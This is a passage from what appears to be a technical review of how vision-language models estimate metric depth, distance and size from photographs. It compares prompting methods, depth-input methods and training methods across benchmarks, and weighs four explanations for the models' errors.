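GPT-5.2 was hardly better on distance than a program that always gives the same answer. The 4B model with tools scored 74 on its part of the benchmark, higher than all of these, but on different questions and frames. Newer models may do better, since GPT-6 Astra estimated depth well in the small robot test mentioned earlier.

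### Reasoning from an object of known size

A much simpler fix is to tell the model to look for an object whose size it knows. Liao and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after noticing that GPT-4o sometimes did so unprompted. On Q-Spatial Bench, its answers were within a factor of two of the truth 83% of the time when it did and 64% of the time when it didn't.

SpatialPrompt turns this habit into an instruction. The short version tells the model to think step by step and start by finding good reference objects. The long version tells it to list up to ten references from large to small, then plan and carry out a calculation from them. The table gives the percentage of answers within a factor of two of the correct value, first for scanned rooms and then for the new photographs with distances measured on site.

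| Model | Rooms: question only | Rooms: "step by step" | Rooms: SpatialPrompt | Photographs: question only | Photographs: "step by step" | Photographs: SpatialPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.6 | 2.9 | 53.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.0 | 18.5 | 52.7 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4V | 28.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.4 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
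| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 60.6 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 36.6 | 32.4 | 45.1 |

Averaged over the two sets, SpatialPrompt raised scores by about 47 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 22 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31 for GPT-4V. Much of the gain came from ending the refusals described in the section on scoring, especially for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose score would have risen with any instruction that made it give a number. For GPT-4V, an instruction to think step by step, which did not mention reference objects, was enough to gain 28 of the 31 points.

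The models that already gave numbers are a better test of whether reference objects improve the estimates. When instructed to use a reference object, GPT-4o gained 2 points, while LLaVA-v1.6-34B lost 9 on the rooms and gained 9 on the photographs. If using a reference object had raised GPT-4o from 64% to 83%, the instruction should have raised its average by much more than 2 points. The original gap therefore probably reflects which questions offered a convenient reference.

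The method also depends on the model's memory for scale. A model that assumes a kitchen counter is 36 inches high will underestimate the height of a stack of towels by 20% if the counter is actually 45 inches high. Metric-Bench avoids this problem by giving the true reference lengths, but the models Xi and colleagues tested still used them poorly, and most did worst in the distance category.

### Adding depth to the input

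Several research models receive an estimate of the scene's geometry along with the photograph. SpatialRGPT processes a relative depth map as if it were a second image. Adding the map raised its scores on most distances but not on widths (see the section on blind tests). Results from two later models show that the form of the added information matters.

In SD-VLM, Chen, Lou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open-weight VLM, on their measurements from scanned rooms. They divided the depth map into patches matching those of the image, averaged the depth in each, and encoded the average as sine and cosine values. They added these values to the features of the corresponding image patch as a third coordinate alongside its row and column.

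On MSMU-Bench, the model scored 56.3% with the depth code and 46.7% after the same training without depth. Adding the depth map as an image instead lowered the score from 46.7% to 22.6%, and writing depth values into the prompt raised it only to 48.8%. LLaVA-1.5-7B without this training scored 19.5%, so the training data contributed about 27 points and the depth code about 10. Half of the depth code's benefit remained under heavy random noise in the depth map, so the model can't have needed precise depth for all of it.

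Liang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiSpatial*, used a point map, which gives the position of every pixel in metres. It contains both the scale and the effect of the camera's focal length, which a relative depth map lacks. They trained PaliGemma 2, a three-billion-parameter VLM, on two billion questions about five million images, and tested it on SpatialRGPT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of answers within 25% of the reference:

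| Model and input | Width | Height | Direct distance | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2, photograph only | 20.3 | 27.1 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5, photograph only | 59.1 | 67.7 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
| HiSpatial, photograph only | 69.9 | 85.0 | 66.9 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| HiSpatial, with an estimated point map | 69.2 | 85.0 | 79.7 | 86.9 | 75.5 |
| HiSpatial, with a measured point map | 70.7 | 84.2 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 79.3 |

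The estimated map came from MoGe-2, a specialist model that takes only the same photograph as input. Adding the map raised the three distance scores by 7 to 16 points and left width and height unchanged. Even measured depth did not help with sizes. This may be because a point map covers only the visible surface and does not mark where an object ends, while the reference answers come from boxes around whole objects. The maps in the last row were also partly estimated, since Liang and colleagues had to fill the gaps in sparse laser readings.

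Across the quantitative tests, a relative depth map from MoGe-2 raised the average from 74.2% to only 75.3%, while the metric point map raised it to 82.0%. The model gained little from the shape of the scene alone when estimating distances in metres.

### Training a model to read depth

*DepthLM* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) trains an ordinary VLM to estimate distance without adding any new input or component. A small arrow is drawn on a photograph, and the model is asked how many metres that point is from the camera and trained on the answer as text. Without this training, most VLMs did little better than a constant answer on indoor photographs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than 40% of the points within 25% of the true distance. The trained three-billion-parameter model more than doubled the accuracy of such models and outperformed two specialist depth models, Depth Pro and Metric3D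 v2.

Two changes to the input made this possible. The first was to mark a point with an arrow instead of giving its coordinates in the text, which raised accuracy on indoor scenes by 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. The second, which had a larger effect, was to resize every photograph so that its focal length is 1,000 pixels. This fixes f in the relation h = fH/Z, so the model no longer has to guess it. Resizing doubled accuracy when the model was trained on photographs from mixed cameras. Writing the camera's settings into the prompt, or training the model to predict them, was no better than ignoring them. Resizing requires knowing the focal length of every photograph.

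#### Whether the gains hold elsewhere

SD-VLM led the best general model by 21 points on its own benchmark, but by only 2.6 points on the 101 new photographs in Q-Spatial Bench, a difference of fewer than three questions. Its gain over its base model held up much better, with the score on Q-Spatial Bench rising from 11.2% to 56.2%. On Chen, Lou and colleagues' version of SpatialRGPT-Bench, which includes street scenes, SD-VLM answered 33.3% of the quantitative questions correctly, compared with 28.7% for the original SpatialRGPT.

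HiSpatial generalized well to the same 101 photographs. It scored 76.2% from the photograph alone, compared with 36.6% for PaliGemma 2 and 63.4% for GPT-5, and adding the point map raised its score to 88.1%. Q-Spatial Bench accepts answers within a factor of two, so a high score does not show that the estimates are precise. Liang and colleagues also warn that training on template questions may leave the model dependent on fixed wording.

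DepthLM's results are mixed. In *DepthEvidence* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a larger version of DepthLM averaged 0.69 over nine depth datasets, while UniDepth V2, a specialist depth model, averaged 0.79. DepthLM also did much worse than ZoeDepth on the street scenes that Bhat and Yamasaki used, though they asked about the distance between two regions, which is harder than the question DepthLM mainly trained on.

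Even for specialist models, good depth estimates do not guarantee good estimates of the distances between points. *Pumpire* (2026), a benchmark of point-to-point distances, compared five such models. MoGe-2 had the best combined ranking for depth and camera estimates, but UniDepth V2 consistently did better on the distances.

### Four explanations

Researchers have blamed the errors on too little training with measurements, visual features that lose detail, the missing scale in a single image, and poor use of information the model already has. These explanations can all be true at once, and how well attempted fixes work helps to judge how much each cause contributes.

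#### Too little training with measurements

HiSpatial's average on SpatialRGPT-Bench rose from about 21% to 72% with no added input, which is the best evidence that models lack suitable training data. DepthLM also supports this, since one labelled point per image was enough with 16 million images.

However, training on more questions of the same kind does not reliably help. *ReVSI* compared two versions of Spatial-MLLM, a video model with spatial training. The version trained on 820,000 samples averaged 40.9, against 40.5 for the one trained on 135,000. On distance questions, the version with more samples did worse, scoring 40.0 against 45.3.

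Training may partly teach models which numbers are plausible. VLM3R-7B's score on ReVSI-Bench's distance questions rose from 1.5 to 61.6 after spatial training, but always giving the most frequent answer scores 40.1. A model could therefore have made about two thirds of that gain by learning only the usual range of answers.

#### Visual features that lose detail

A VLM compresses the photograph into a limited number of features before the language model receives it, and fine edges may be lost. This would matter most for small objects and narrow tolerances. If a cup spans 100 pixels and the model misplaces each edge by 5 pixels, the width can be off by 10%. In the early SpatialVLM experiment, a trainable vision encoder helped mainly at the 10% tolerance, which is consistent with this, though the gain came from six answers.

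Detail lost in the vision encoder can't explain errors of a factor of two. HiSpatial kept its vision encoder fixed during training and still learned to estimate 85% of heights to within 25% of the true value, so the encoder's features must already have contained much of the information the task needs.

#### Scale that one image cannot give

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, provide the strongest evidence that scale is a limit in its own right. They tested 11 specialist depth models on 4,406 everyday images, most of them both with and without the true camera settings. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels had a depth within a factor of about 1.25 of the true depth. The best model failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong, and multiplying each failed depth map by the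 ideal factor rescued 98.3% of them.

Many of the hardest images showed an empty table. In one dataset, a robot arm filmed the same path twice, with and without objects on the table, and 10 of the 11 models made smaller scale errors when the objects were there. Objects of familiar size evidently help specialist models find the scale, as they help people. A photograph of a blank wall contains no such objects, so the wall could be 1 m or 5 m away.

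In the same study, though, the best specialist made a usable estimate from a single image more than 90% of the time. In HiSpatial, likewise, the measured point map raised the average score by only about 2 points over the estimated one, so at a 25% tolerance the scale that MoGe-2 recovered from the photograph was nearly as good as the true one. Under the stricter MRA scoring used by Grange and Glantz, true boxes added 0.20 to the score, so missing scale matters more when answers must be more precise.

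If a VLM's only fault were a consistent bias in scale, multiplying all its answers by one number would correct them. Bhat and Yamasaki fitted the best such number for each model. It cut the average error of VILA1.5-3B from 15.1 m to 6.8 m, but reduced SpatialRGPT's only from 7.5 m to 7.2 m and slightly increased DepthLM's, to 5.8 m. Most of the models they tested had errors that varied from scene to scene.

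#### Poor use of information already present

MoGe-2 takes only the photograph as input, yet its point map raised HiSpatial's score on horizontal distance by almost 16 points. This gap therefore can't come from scale that the image lacks. The information was in the picture, or in what a model can learn from many pictures, and two billion training questions had not taught the VLM to extract all of it.

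The failures to use explicit help suggest the same thing. Qwen3.5-4B did worse when given the camera's settings as text, and SD-VLM's base model did worse when given the depth map as an image. Some models also answer wrongly even though their hidden states contain the right depth order, as described in the section on height in the picture.

Wei and colleagues designed their model around this problem. It predicts a depth for every pixel, summarizes the prediction for each object named in the question, and feeds the summary back to the language model as extra input labelled with that object. For example, a question might ask which objects to the right of a cabinet are between 1.30 m and 1.33 m from the camera. They report that the full model had higher overall accuracy than other VLMs and a copy without the extra input, on both comparison and metric questions. The benchmark is their own and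 every question includes the focal length, so the result does not establish how well the method would work on an ordinary snapshot.
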